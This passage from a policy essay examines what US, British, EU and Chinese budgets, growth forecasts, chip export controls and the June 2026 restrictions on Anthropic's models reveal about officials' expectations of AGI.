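An agency's budget also doesn't show how much influence it has. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's models in the days before the Commerce Department forced them offline, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. An administration could want better information about AI without wanting an independent office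 to publish it.

### What Congress had decided by December

The House's version of the 2027 budget would give NIST $1,299.8 million, far more than the president requested. It would restore funding for the manufacturing programme and for House members' local projects, which would receive $274.6 million in earmarks. The laboratories, which do the measurement science, would get $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested.

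The Senate Appropriations Committee published the text of its bill on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no separate figure for CAISI. It also doesn't show how much of the $1.1 billion is for earmarks, so the change from 2026 could look like a cut of 40% or of 7%, depending on the baseline. According to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026), the Senate, unlike the House, proposed modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programmes.

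The same bill would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, up from $235 million in 2026. The increase is almost 18 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. The bureau also controls exports of many goods unrelated to AI, so only part of the increase concerns chips or models.

When the Senate published its bill, Congress had not settled any of these figures. It had passed a stopgap that continues 2026 funding until 11 December, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). At a rate of $10 million a year, CAISI gets about $2 million for the 72 days the stopgap covers. The draft of the stopgap, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), also requires agencies to take only "the most limited funding action" and bars them from starting projects that had no funding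 in 2026.

CAISI entered fiscal 2027 without a budget increase, although the president had requested one, his science adviser had supported one and the House Science Committee had voted unanimously to authorise one. Someone who looked only at the flat budget would underestimate how much all three supported CAISI.

### Money for building AI and money for guarding against it

A government's total spending on AI includes money to build or use it, as when an army buys autonomous drones, and money to guard against it, as when a laboratory checks whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent. Spending on safeguards suggests that officials think AI is dangerous, while the rest suggests that they think it's useful, which nearly everyone believes.

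| Programme | Amount | Stage | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | Up to $10 million for 2026 | Appropriation | Guarding |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | About £66 million a year | Operating budget | Guarding |
| AI Office, European Union | €46.5 million to set it up in 2024 | Money moved from other programmes | Both |
| Autonomous systems, Pentagon | $13.4 billion for 2026 | Request | Using |
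| Genesis Mission, US Department of Energy | More than $320 million, announced in December 2025 | Awards | Building and using |
| "Digital leadership", EU budget for 2028 to 2034 | €51.5 billion over seven years | The Commission's proposal | Building and using |

Britain spends the most on a dedicated testing body. Transformer reports that the AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, and more than three times the staff. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so Britain spends nearly 50 times as much relative to its economy. That ratio doesn't measure how much more worried British officials are, because a testing laboratory needs a certain number of specialists whatever the size of the economy, and other American agencies also study dangerous models. But these reasons can't explain the whole gap, and Britain has kept funding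 the institute under governments of both main parties.

The EU's AI Office is harder to classify because it both enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and promotes European AI. In 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside experts to help it assess models, including one contract on loss of control. That contract is small, but it is fairly specific evidence that the office is concerned about loss of control, since an office worried only about disinformation would have had no use for it.

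The much larger EU figure, €51.5 billion, comes from the long-term budget of nearly €2 trillion that the European Commission proposed in July 2025. Von der Leyen was promoting this budget when she forecast AI close to human reasoning. That sum also covers chips, networks and other digital technology, and works out at about €7.4 billion a year. The Commission might have proposed the same amount if it had expected only a successful software industry.

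The Pentagon's $13.4 billion was mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. In June 2025 the department signed a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and in July it signed contracts of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each contract's ceiling was 20 times what Congress later allowed CAISI. The Department of Energy's money is for research in fields such as fusion and materials.

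The Pentagon's request was more than 1,000 times CAISI's appropriation, but this ratio is a poor measure of how officials compare AI's benefits with its dangers. Aircraft cost more than researchers, so a government that bought 100 drones and hired 100 safety testers would spend far more on the drones even if it didn't think they mattered more. Spending on AI's benefits and spending on its dangers also overlap. CAISI's request includes plans to help American firms sell AI, and part of any weapons programme's budget pays for testing.

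### Does a small safety budget show disbelief?

There is a serious case that small safety budgets reflect disbelief that AI could soon cause a catastrophe. Congress gave CAISI at most $10 million the same year it gave NIST $663 million for projects that legislators had picked. If most members had seen a real chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade, some would surely have given up a new laboratory at a local university to pay for more AI tests.

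The earlier funding formula shows how little worry it should take. Raising CAISI's authorisation from $20 million to $100 million would have added $80 million a year. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and the extra tests would remove one-thousandth of the risk. The money is then worth spending if the yearly chance of catastrophe is at least

$80 million / (0.001 × $10 trillion) = 0.008,

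or 1 in 125. Many AI researchers have given higher figures than that. But the sum depends on the one-thousandth, which nobody knows. Obernolte's reason for withdrawing the amendment was that nobody could say what CAISI needed to do its job. A legislator can be frightened of AI and still not know what $80 million of testing would achieve.

Company spending on AI, often cited to explain small government budgets, can explain low public spending on building AI but not on protection, as the comparison with the Soviet bomb showed. AI companies test their own models, but Transformer points out that the safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several weaknesses that Britain's institute found and none that CAISI found. Public money seems to have bought tests that the companies hadn't done, or hadn't done as well.

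Skilled staff are scarce too. An AI researcher can earn several times a civil servant's salary, so an agency may be unable to spend a large budget well. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts. Obernolte's bill would limit how many specialists CAISI could hire on special terms, and he withdrew an amendment that would have removed the limit because he didn't know the right number. But Britain recruits from much the same pool. Its institute has six times CAISI's money and three times its staff, so it has about twice as much to spend per person. A government that badly wanted testers could also spend more per person, and one that dismisses a qualified director after four days is partly responsible for its staff shortage.

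A government can also make companies pay for protection. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a July bill that would require the largest AI developers to pass independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks. Suppose such a law made ten companies spend $50 million each, and a $20 million agency enforced it. The public budget would account for about 4% of the money spent on protection. This reply works well for the EU, where the AI Act already puts such duties on developers, but less well for the US federal government, which has only a bill.

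Some spending on AI may also be secret. The US government publishes the total budget of its intelligence agencies, about $106 billion in 2024, but not how they divide it. One per cent of that would be 100 times CAISI's appropriation, and outsiders wouldn't see it. The National Security Agency has had an AI Security Center since 2023, so some work of this type exists. But anyone can use an invisible budget to support any theory, so the possibility of secret spending is a reason to be less confident that officials are calm, not a reason to think they are frightened.

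Some of what a government does about AI never appears as a budget line. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recalls that after Anthropic released its Mythos model, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Those officials' time is expensive, but no budget records it as spending on AI safety. The think tank complains that the effort was improvised. Weeks later, the agency that protects American power grids and water systems still couldn't use the model. The think tank argues that the government needs lasting capacity at CAISI so that the next model doesn't surprise officials.

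Even after these replies, the small American budget is moderate evidence against the belief that catastrophe is likely soon and that government testing would do a lot to prevent it. Few people who believed both things and controlled the money would have settled for $10 million. The budget is much weaker evidence about whether officials expect AGI, or whether they fear a catastrophe that they don't know how to prevent. The request to more than double the office's budget in a year of deep cuts also suggests that officials aren't indifferent, since habit alone doesn't explain it.

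### What official forecasters expect from AI

Errors in growth forecasts affect budgets because tax receipts rise and fall with the economy. In November 2025 Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body whose forecasts the government must use for its budgets, cut its forecast of yearly productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1%. That change alone lowered expected tax receipts for 2029–30 by about £16 billion. A finance minister facing such a gap has to raise taxes, cut spending or borrow.

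An office that expected AGI within a few years would have to forecast dramatic changes. Official forecasters do include AI, but they assume its effect is small. In its February 2026 outlook, the nonpartisan US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain. By 2036, AI would leave output about 1% higher than it would be without AI. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) assumed in its November 2025 forecast that AI would add about 0.2 points to yearly productivity growth by 2030.

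The White House's economists write about AI more boldly. A January 2026 report from the president's Council of Economic Advisers compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and suggested that countries leading in AI could pull away from the rest. But it cited a wide range of outside estimates of AI's effect on growth without endorsing one. The administration has aimed for growth of about 3% a year, and it credits tax cuts and deregulation as well as AI, so outsiders can't tell how much it expects from AI alone. A White House also has a motive for optimism that the CBO lacks, because forecasting faster growth makes the president's deficits look smaller.

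Official growth forecasts are far from an AGI scenario, as compounding over a decade shows. An economy that starts at 100 and grows at an annual rate g reaches 100 × (1 + g)^10 after ten years.

| Yearly growth | Economy after ten years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7%: roughly the CBO's forecast without AI | 118 | 41 years |
| 1.8%: roughly the CBO's forecast with AI | 120 | 39 years |
| 3%: the administration's aim | 134 | 23 years |
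| 10%: about China's pace in its fastest decades | 259 | 7 years |
| 30%: a common definition of explosive growth | 1,379 | Under 3 years |

In the CBO's forecast, AI makes the economy about 1% larger after a decade. In the 30% scenario, the economy is by then more than 11 times as large as the CBO forecasts. Economists disagree about whether AGI would cause growth like that. Laws, construction times and tasks that people want other people to do could slow it down. But even an AGI that raised yearly growth only to 3% would have 13 times the effect that the CBO assumes.

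These forecasts meet most of the earlier test for an institution's belief. Governments plan around them, and forecasters revise them when the evidence changes, as the OBR did with productivity. Forecasters also chose the AI figures after studying the question, rather than relying on default assumptions. The two offices worked separately, though they probably read many of the same economists. It's reasonable to say that the fiscal parts of the American and British governments plan for AI to be a useful technology of a familiar type.

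### Why forecasters publish the middle case

The forecasters' views on AGI are less clear, because their rules produce forecasts that reveal little about what they think of unlikely outcomes. The CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and the OBR aims for a figure that the economy is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Both forecasts are therefore close to a median, which barely changes in response to a small chance of an enormous change.

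Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance of 1.7% growth a year for the next decade and a 5% chance of 30%. The median forecast is 1.7%, and the economy ends at 118. The average outcome is very different:

0.95 × 118 + 0.05 × 1,379 ≈ 181,

which is what steady growth of about 6% a year would produce. If the chance of explosive growth rose to 40%, the median in this simple example would still be 1.7%. It would jump only when the chance passed 50%.

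A published forecast of 1.8% therefore shows that the office thinks explosive growth in the next decade is less likely than not. It can't show whether the office puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5. That difference matters far more to a legislature deciding how much to spend on preparation than a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the central forecast.

Forecasters have good reasons for these rules. If an economy had a 95% chance of ordinary growth and a 5% chance of explosive growth, a government that set next year's taxes and spending for the average outcome would almost certainly go deeply into debt. Forecasters also have to defend their numbers to politicians of every party, which is easier if the numbers are based on past experience. That experience includes electricity and computers, which both took decades to raise productivity noticeably, but it doesn't include AGI. An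 office that predicts 1.8% growth when everyone else does will also get less blame for missing a boom than one that wrongly predicts a boom.

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of possible paths for American income per person. One line rose slightly above the usual trend because of AI. Another rose steeply after machines surpassed humans, and a third fell to zero because humans had gone extinct. The bank's economists saw little evidence for putting much weight on the last two. Still, the chart shows that people inside official institutions have considered both outcomes, which we couldn't learn from the central forecasts of the CBO and OBR.

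Forecasts also go out of date quickly. The CBO and the OBR each publish only a few full forecasts a year, and both figures above predate the strongest models of 2026. If they later raise their estimate of AI's contribution from 0.1 points to 0.3, the change will be better evidence of what they have learned than either figure alone.

Tax policy might reveal more than a growth forecast. The US government raises most of its money from taxes on what people earn, and AGI could do much of the work people are now paid for. A treasury that saw a one-in-five chance of AGI within ten years would have an urgent reason to work out what to tax instead, even if its official growth forecast stayed at 1.8%. A plan with drafts of the new taxes and a date for reviewing them would be much stronger evidence that the treasury took AGI seriously than a growth forecast raised by a tenth of a percentage point.

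## Export controls on chips and models

Export controls look like better evidence of a government's beliefs than a growth forecast, because a government that imposes them accepts immediate losses. American chip makers lose sales in the world's largest chip market, allies resent rules that bind their companies too, and China can hold back goods that American factories need. An administration that thought AI was ordinary software would seem to have little reason to accept these consequences.

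A government that doubted the importance of advanced AI might have lost less from these controls than it seems, however. Nvidia and other chip makers bear most of the lost sales, while American AI companies may gain. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay reprinted by Kritik Bakis, Sullivan and Feldman count export controls among the policies that implicitly subsidize the American AI industry, since they hold back its strongest competitors. The government's own losses are mostly diplomatic, so a control that endangers a trade deal is better evidence of belief than one imposed when relations are already poor.

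### Four years of chip rules

| Date | What Washington did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China | Weeks before the release of ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | A year of rapid progress in chatbots |
| January 2025 | Issued the "diffusion rule", a licensing system for AI chips worldwide | The Biden administration's last days |
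| April 2025 | Halted sales of the H20, a newer chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the limits | A trade war with China |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule | Protests from industry and allies |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, reportedly for 15% of the revenue | Trade talks with Beijing |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, for 25% of the proceeds | A summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia |
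| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries | A scandal over chip smuggling |

Several of these decisions took effect slowly or only in part. The diffusion rule would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of some models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The Trump administration promised to replace it but didn't formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

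The H200 decision also had a long delay. Trump announced it in December 2025, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Under the conditions Brookings lists, sales to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, and sellers had to check their customers to prevent military use. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect its 25% as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

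In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The low number doesn't necessarily mean that Washington was quietly blocking sales it had approved. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster, and China had its own limits on imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

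Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. As of early December, the most advanced American chips remain banned in China, and the H200 is legal with a licence, but Nvidia isn't shipping any H200s there.

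### The argument from superintelligence

People who infer beliefs from these rules usually start from an argument about what the rules should be. It has four steps.

1. The most capable models need very large numbers of the best chips, which China can't yet make for itself.
2. If China can't buy those chips, its AI companies fall behind, perhaps by a few years.
3. If superintelligence is close, a few years could decide which country gets it first and gains a lasting advantage. Lost chip sales are trivial by comparison.
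4. If AI is levelling off, a few years' lead is worth much less. Lost sales then matter more, particularly if Chinese chip makers use the protected market to improve.

Anyone who accepts this argument, and assumes that officials do too, will read tighter rules as a sign that officials expect superintelligence and looser rules as a sign that they don't. Transformer reasoned this way when it attributed the H20 licence partly to David Sacks's disbelief in transformative AI. It conceded that if Sacks were right, the controls might not make much sense, because the economic case for them was weak.

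Some evidence of the Biden administration's beliefs comes from outside the rules themselves. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, traces the 2022 controls mainly to the National Security Council, Brookings reports. He says officials there had noticed the "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computing time, and had decided that better chips would mean better AI. The timing supports his account, because the controls were issued in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

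Still, an official can believe that chips drive progress in AI without believing that progress will soon reach AGI. One who expected only better drones and faster codebreaking could have read the same research and written the same rules. The Brookings commentary also attributes the 2023 update and the diffusion rule to hopes of reaching superintelligence first, but cites no document that shows this motive.

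A planning exercise would be better evidence, because officials hold one to inform themselves. According to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, which summarises other outlets' reporting, Sullivan organised a simulation of an AI arms race in the White House Situation Room in 2022. The possible outcomes included trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. If that second-hand account is accurate, some senior officials considered AGI worth including in a planning exercise in the year of the first controls. The results are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how likely those officials thought AGI was. Including AGI or war as a possible outcome does not mean they predicted it.

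By 2026 former officials and outside analysts were arguing openly about whether superintelligence justified the controls. In their essay, Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions: whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", whether breakthroughs will be hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. They combine the answers into eight possible worlds and suggest a policy for each. Their suggestions on export controls for the four worlds where China is racing are roughly as follows.

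| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is achievable | Tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" | Controls may buy time, but are useless if China has good chips of its own |
| AI stays bounded and jagged | Controls remain valuable, as long as they don't hinder American sales elsewhere | Controls offer less and may even backfire |

The table shows that a chip rule alone reveals little about whether a government expects superintelligence. A government that expects AI to level off could still want strict controls if it thinks China will struggle to catch up, while one that expects superintelligence could relax them if it thinks China will copy any breakthrough within months. To infer from the rule what a government expects of AI, an observer must already know how hard it thinks catching up will be for China.

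Sullivan and Feldman don't say which world is most likely. They advise the government to choose a base case, prepare for the dangerous alternatives and note which policies it could reverse. Sullivan opposed the H200 decision, calling it "nuts" and a gift to China's leaders, whereas the February 2026 commentary from Brookings argues that Washington may be right to loosen the controls. His opposition fits either box in the left-hand column, so it doesn't prove that he expects superintelligence.

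The Brookings commentary answers the essay's first question by arguing that AI has stalled. It says that scaling has hit a wall and that the leading language models are commodities that differ mainly in price and ease of use. That premise is now out of date. By April 2026, two months after the commentary appeared, Anthropic had a model whose hacking ability alarmed governments, and progress since then has shown no sign of levelling off.

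The commentary could still be right that controls make less sense if superintelligence isn't imminent. One of its examples supports this claim: GLM-5, a capable Chinese model whose makers relied on Chinese chips. If China can build competitive models without Nvidia, American controls lose sales for US companies while delaying China only a little. But this is an argument about whether the controls work, and it would weaken the case for them even if superintelligence were two years away.

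There is also evidence that the controls did slow China down. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Someone who wanted Washington to drop the controls would have done better to call them useless, so his remark is more believable than most statements by an interested party. A delay can also be useful even without superintelligence, for example if it keeps a rival army's targeting software a generation behind. So the conditional argument holds only for an official who thinks superintelligence is the main reason to keep China behind.

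### Other reasons to tighten or loosen

Many officials support export controls for reasons other than an expectation of AGI. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Someone who expects AGI could have said what Scott did, but Warren's argument applies equally to other military technology, such as radar. If nearly every senator would restrict chips for Warren's reason, their support for the controls is almost no evidence of what they expect AI to become.

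There are more possible motives for loosening controls than for tightening them, and one is money. Transformer calculated that if Nvidia sold $15 billion worth of H20s, a 15% share would bring the government $2.25 billion. A 25% share of the $2.4 billion in licensed chips that Nvidia sold before it stopped comes to $600 million. That is 60 times what Congress allowed CAISI for 2026, but the federal government spends more than that in an hour. The revenue can't have mattered much to the budget, though it may have mattered to a president who likes to announce good deals.

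Trade talks explain the timing better. Trump's first clear move on the H200 followed an October 2025 summit at which he and Xi discussed Chinese purchases of American chips. The H20 reversal also came before talks, and Phenomenal World (2025) describes China hawks who assumed that such a conciliatory move must be a bid for concessions from Beijing. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them to China. Trump himself suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and added, "I understand both sides of it" (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

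Lobbying explains some of the same decisions. Reuters reports that the January rule followed months of effort by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In April, Huang told an interviewer that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He argued partly that the United States keeps some influence over Chinese companies if they build their software around American chips, whereas a ban gives Chinese chip makers a captive market. Nvidia would profit from selling to China whether or not this argument is correct, but officials can sincerely believe it, and Phenomenal World saw the H20 reversal as a hint that the administration had changed its theory of how to compete with China.

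The dependence argument makes the inference even less certain, because it can justify selling chips even if AGI is near. A government might think that AGI is near and that China would build it with its own chips if it had to. That government could see selling the H200, which is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips, as the safer choice. This view is uncommon among people who expect AGI soon, but it is coherent.

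The handling of the H20 chip is the best reason to doubt that beliefs about AGI drove these decisions. The Trump administration halted sales of the chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Officials are unlikely to have changed their minds about AGI twice in so short a time, but tariff negotiations can change direction in a week.

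The tightening in November 2026 also has rival explanations. Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an American chip could often rent time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. The new rule requires a licence to export chips when the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Frontier models train on many times that number, so the rule also covers Chinese companies that only want to run large online services. It also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips will be diverted from those countries.

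The rule was a serious act, judging by what it put at risk. It came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year, and the trade truce was fragile. A government with no strong reason to restrict Chinese computing could have waited two weeks. But the administration also had a scandal to deal with. Huang had resigned a few days earlier over ties to a former Megaspeed executive (Nvidia's board later reinstated him), and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that affair. Congress was already preparing to investigate, so waiting was risky too.

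The announcement also leaves it unclear whose view the rule reflects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say publicly that someone else wrote their rules. The Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, may have been distancing itself from the decision, or the White House may have made it publish the wording as a reprimand. Both readings fit Trump's admission that Commerce and the Treasury had clashed. The "super intelligence" in the title is only the federal label for AI.

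The delay before the November rule may be more informative about officials' beliefs than the rule itself. Two administrations let Chinese companies use American chips remotely for four years, which anyone who thought that computing power would decide who reached superintelligence would have considered a major gap in the controls. The practice was publicly known, and the House passed a bill against it that Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced in 2025. Officials may have doubted their legal power to act, since Lawler told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports didn't cover cloud services. The November rule avoided this problem by regulating what buyers do with the chips, without waiting for Lawler's bill. An administration that feared losing a race to superintelligence would probably have tried something similar sooner.

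Enforcement supports the same conclusion. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he now believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and agents visited the company in mid-2025, but the dispute over who should have restricted its supplies was still going on in November 2026. That pace is normal for a customs case, but it would be very slow if officials believed that those particular chips might decide the balance of power.

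### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models

Chip controls limit what a rival can build. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished models, which brought the government much closer to deciding what an American company could release in the United States.

In April, Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a small group of companies and agencies so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Its hacking ability led to months of argument about who should have access. Most of the dates that follow come from Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

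- 2 June: Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models. Companies would submit a model 30 days before release, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. The order stated that it authorised no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".
- 5 June: A national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.
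- 12 June: The Commerce Department barred everyone except US nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies.
- 13 June: Anthropic suspended both models for all users.
- 26 June: The government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected large American companies and agencies. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.
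- 30 June: Lutnick lifted the restrictions in a letter to Anthropic.
- 1 July: Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide, while Anthropic worked with the government to widen access to Mythos.

Ten days after promising in the order not to license models, the administration imposed restrictions that worked like the refusal of a licence. Anyone who had judged how worried it was from the text of the order would have underestimated its concern. The restrictions could also lead a reader to overestimate that concern, because they lasted less than three weeks.

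The simplest explanation for these controls is fear of hacking. The alarm over Mythos began with its ability to find flaws in software. The order in which access returned also fits, since Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as having stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, went back to the general public while Mythos stayed with chosen partners. But a ban by nationality fits this explanation less well, because it stopped foreign cyber defenders from using the models and, on paper, left American criminals free to use them. The European Union also lost access that Anthropic had offered it only days before. The ban may have been this crude because export law gives the Commerce Department power over foreigners' access and much less over what Americans sell to one another.

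News reports at the time also mentioned a weakness in the models' safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with an attack. Unlike a general fear of hacking, such a weakness would explain why the directive covered Fable 5, the model that Anthropic considered safer. If engineers could repair the weakness, that would also explain why the government relented so quickly. But Chatham House's account of the episode doesn't mention it, and the government has published nothing to confirm it.

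Others blame the administration's feud with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a step it had never taken against an American firm, and the two were fighting in court. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that this history and the secrecy around the decision leave little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt. The order of events gives this view some support, as does the fact that Anthropic received a directive while OpenAI received a request.

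Yet the feud can't fully explain the restrictions. OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House and still had to hold back its new model until, as Axios reported, the government approved a broad launch on 8 July. Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries, which would be hard to explain if the government only wanted to hurt the company. Lutnick also lifted the restrictions while the court case was still going on, when a grudge would have been a reason to keep them. The Center for American Progress itself concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. A plausible reading is that officials were worried about hacking and that the feud made them harsher and less willing to talk first.

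The administration's later actions support the view that the worry was real. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress calls the result, in effect, a licensing system. If the administration had acted only to punish Anthropic, it would not have needed to review OpenAI's models or build a lasting process. But it might have wanted both if it enjoyed having power over a rich industry, and because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check which risks it covers.

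The later record offers much less support for the idea that officials expected AGI. All of the restrictions concerned who could use a finished model, not what companies could train, and Chatham House points out that restricting a model just before release does nothing to slow frontier development. In November the Commerce Department's rule on remote access also abolished the export category for model weights that the diffusion rule had created. The June directive had shown that the department could restrict a model without that category. Still, an administration that expected to have an AGI to protect within a few years would have had good reason to keep the category or replace it with a better one.

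### Three hypotheses about the Trump administration

The chip decisions and the June episode allow a rough comparison of three explanations for the Trump administration's conduct: it expects AGI soon, it fears near-term misuse of AI for hacking, or it acts mainly on commercial and political motives. The percentages below are invented guesses at how often a government fitting each explanation would have done what this one did, given its earlier actions.

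| Act | Expects AGI soon | Fears near-term cyber misuse | Commercial and political motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the best chips from China | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Sells China the H200 for a 25% payment | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Restores access within three weeks | 20% | 50% | 60% |

The ban on the best chips fits all three hypotheses. A government that expects AGI is only about 1.3 times as likely to impose it as one with commercial and political motives, so this ban, the most famous of the export controls, is the least useful for telling the hypotheses apart. Sales of the H200 separate them much better, because most people who expect AGI soon and want to reach it before China would refuse to sell. The June restrictions are evidence against purely commercial motives, since they hurt a leading American company and embarrassed an administration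 that had just promised not to license models. The retreat after 18 days is mainly evidence against the hypothesis that the government expects AGI, because someone who believed that Mythos 5 was close to AGI would have found it hard to be satisfied so quickly.

If an observer starts out thinking the three explanations are equally likely, multiplying down each column gives 0.009 for AGI, 0.072 for cyber misuse and 0.050 for commercial and political motives. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 7%, 55% and 38%.

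The result depends heavily on the H200 figure. Suppose 40% of governments that expect AGI soon would sell the chip, perhaps because they think it is too weak to matter or that China will copy any breakthrough anyway. The share for AGI then rises from 7% to about 23%. Sullivan and Feldman's second question concerns this point, and no public document establishes what the administration thinks about it.

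Another difficulty is that "commercial and political motives" can explain almost anything. A trade deal explains sales to China, a scandal explains a crackdown, and a grudge explains the events of June. But an observer can't consistently assign a high probability to every act under this hypothesis. If a government with these motives would sell the H200 with 60% probability, it would refuse with 40% probability.

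The hypotheses also aren't mutually exclusive, and different officials may hold different views. The Treasury wanted tighter limits on Megaspeed while the Commerce Department held back, yet the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The calculation supports only the claim that fear of cyber misuse and ordinary politics are enough to explain the administration's export decisions, without assuming that anyone expects AGI. The 55% doesn't measure how worried the government is about hackers. Some officials may still privately expect AGI but have lost the argument over the H200.

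Commercial motives explain little about the Biden administration's export controls. It didn't sell exceptions for a share of the revenue, and its controls angered the country's most valuable chip company. The main alternative to a belief in AGI is that officials wanted a conventional military advantage, which explains the 2022 and 2023 rules quite well. It explains the diffusion rule less well, because that rule reached far beyond China and covered the weights of some models as well as chips. Officials who wanted only to keep chips out of Chinese weapons had little reason to go that far, unless they were thinking mostly of smuggling through third countries. But the administration issued the rule just before it left office, when its successors would have to deal with the angry allies. It therefore risked less politically by issuing the most ambitious American control on AI than it first appears.

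Lutnick may soon have to answer questions about some of this, because the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senators could ask who requested the June directive, which test results those people had seen, and what had changed by the time Lutnick lifted it.

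## China: one record read two ways

China's leaders discuss AI in private, and outsiders learn what they decided from short official summaries and the plans that follow. China has no equivalent of the Senate hearings at which American officials have to explain their export controls. Researchers who have read the same documents disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build AGI.

### How a phrase travels

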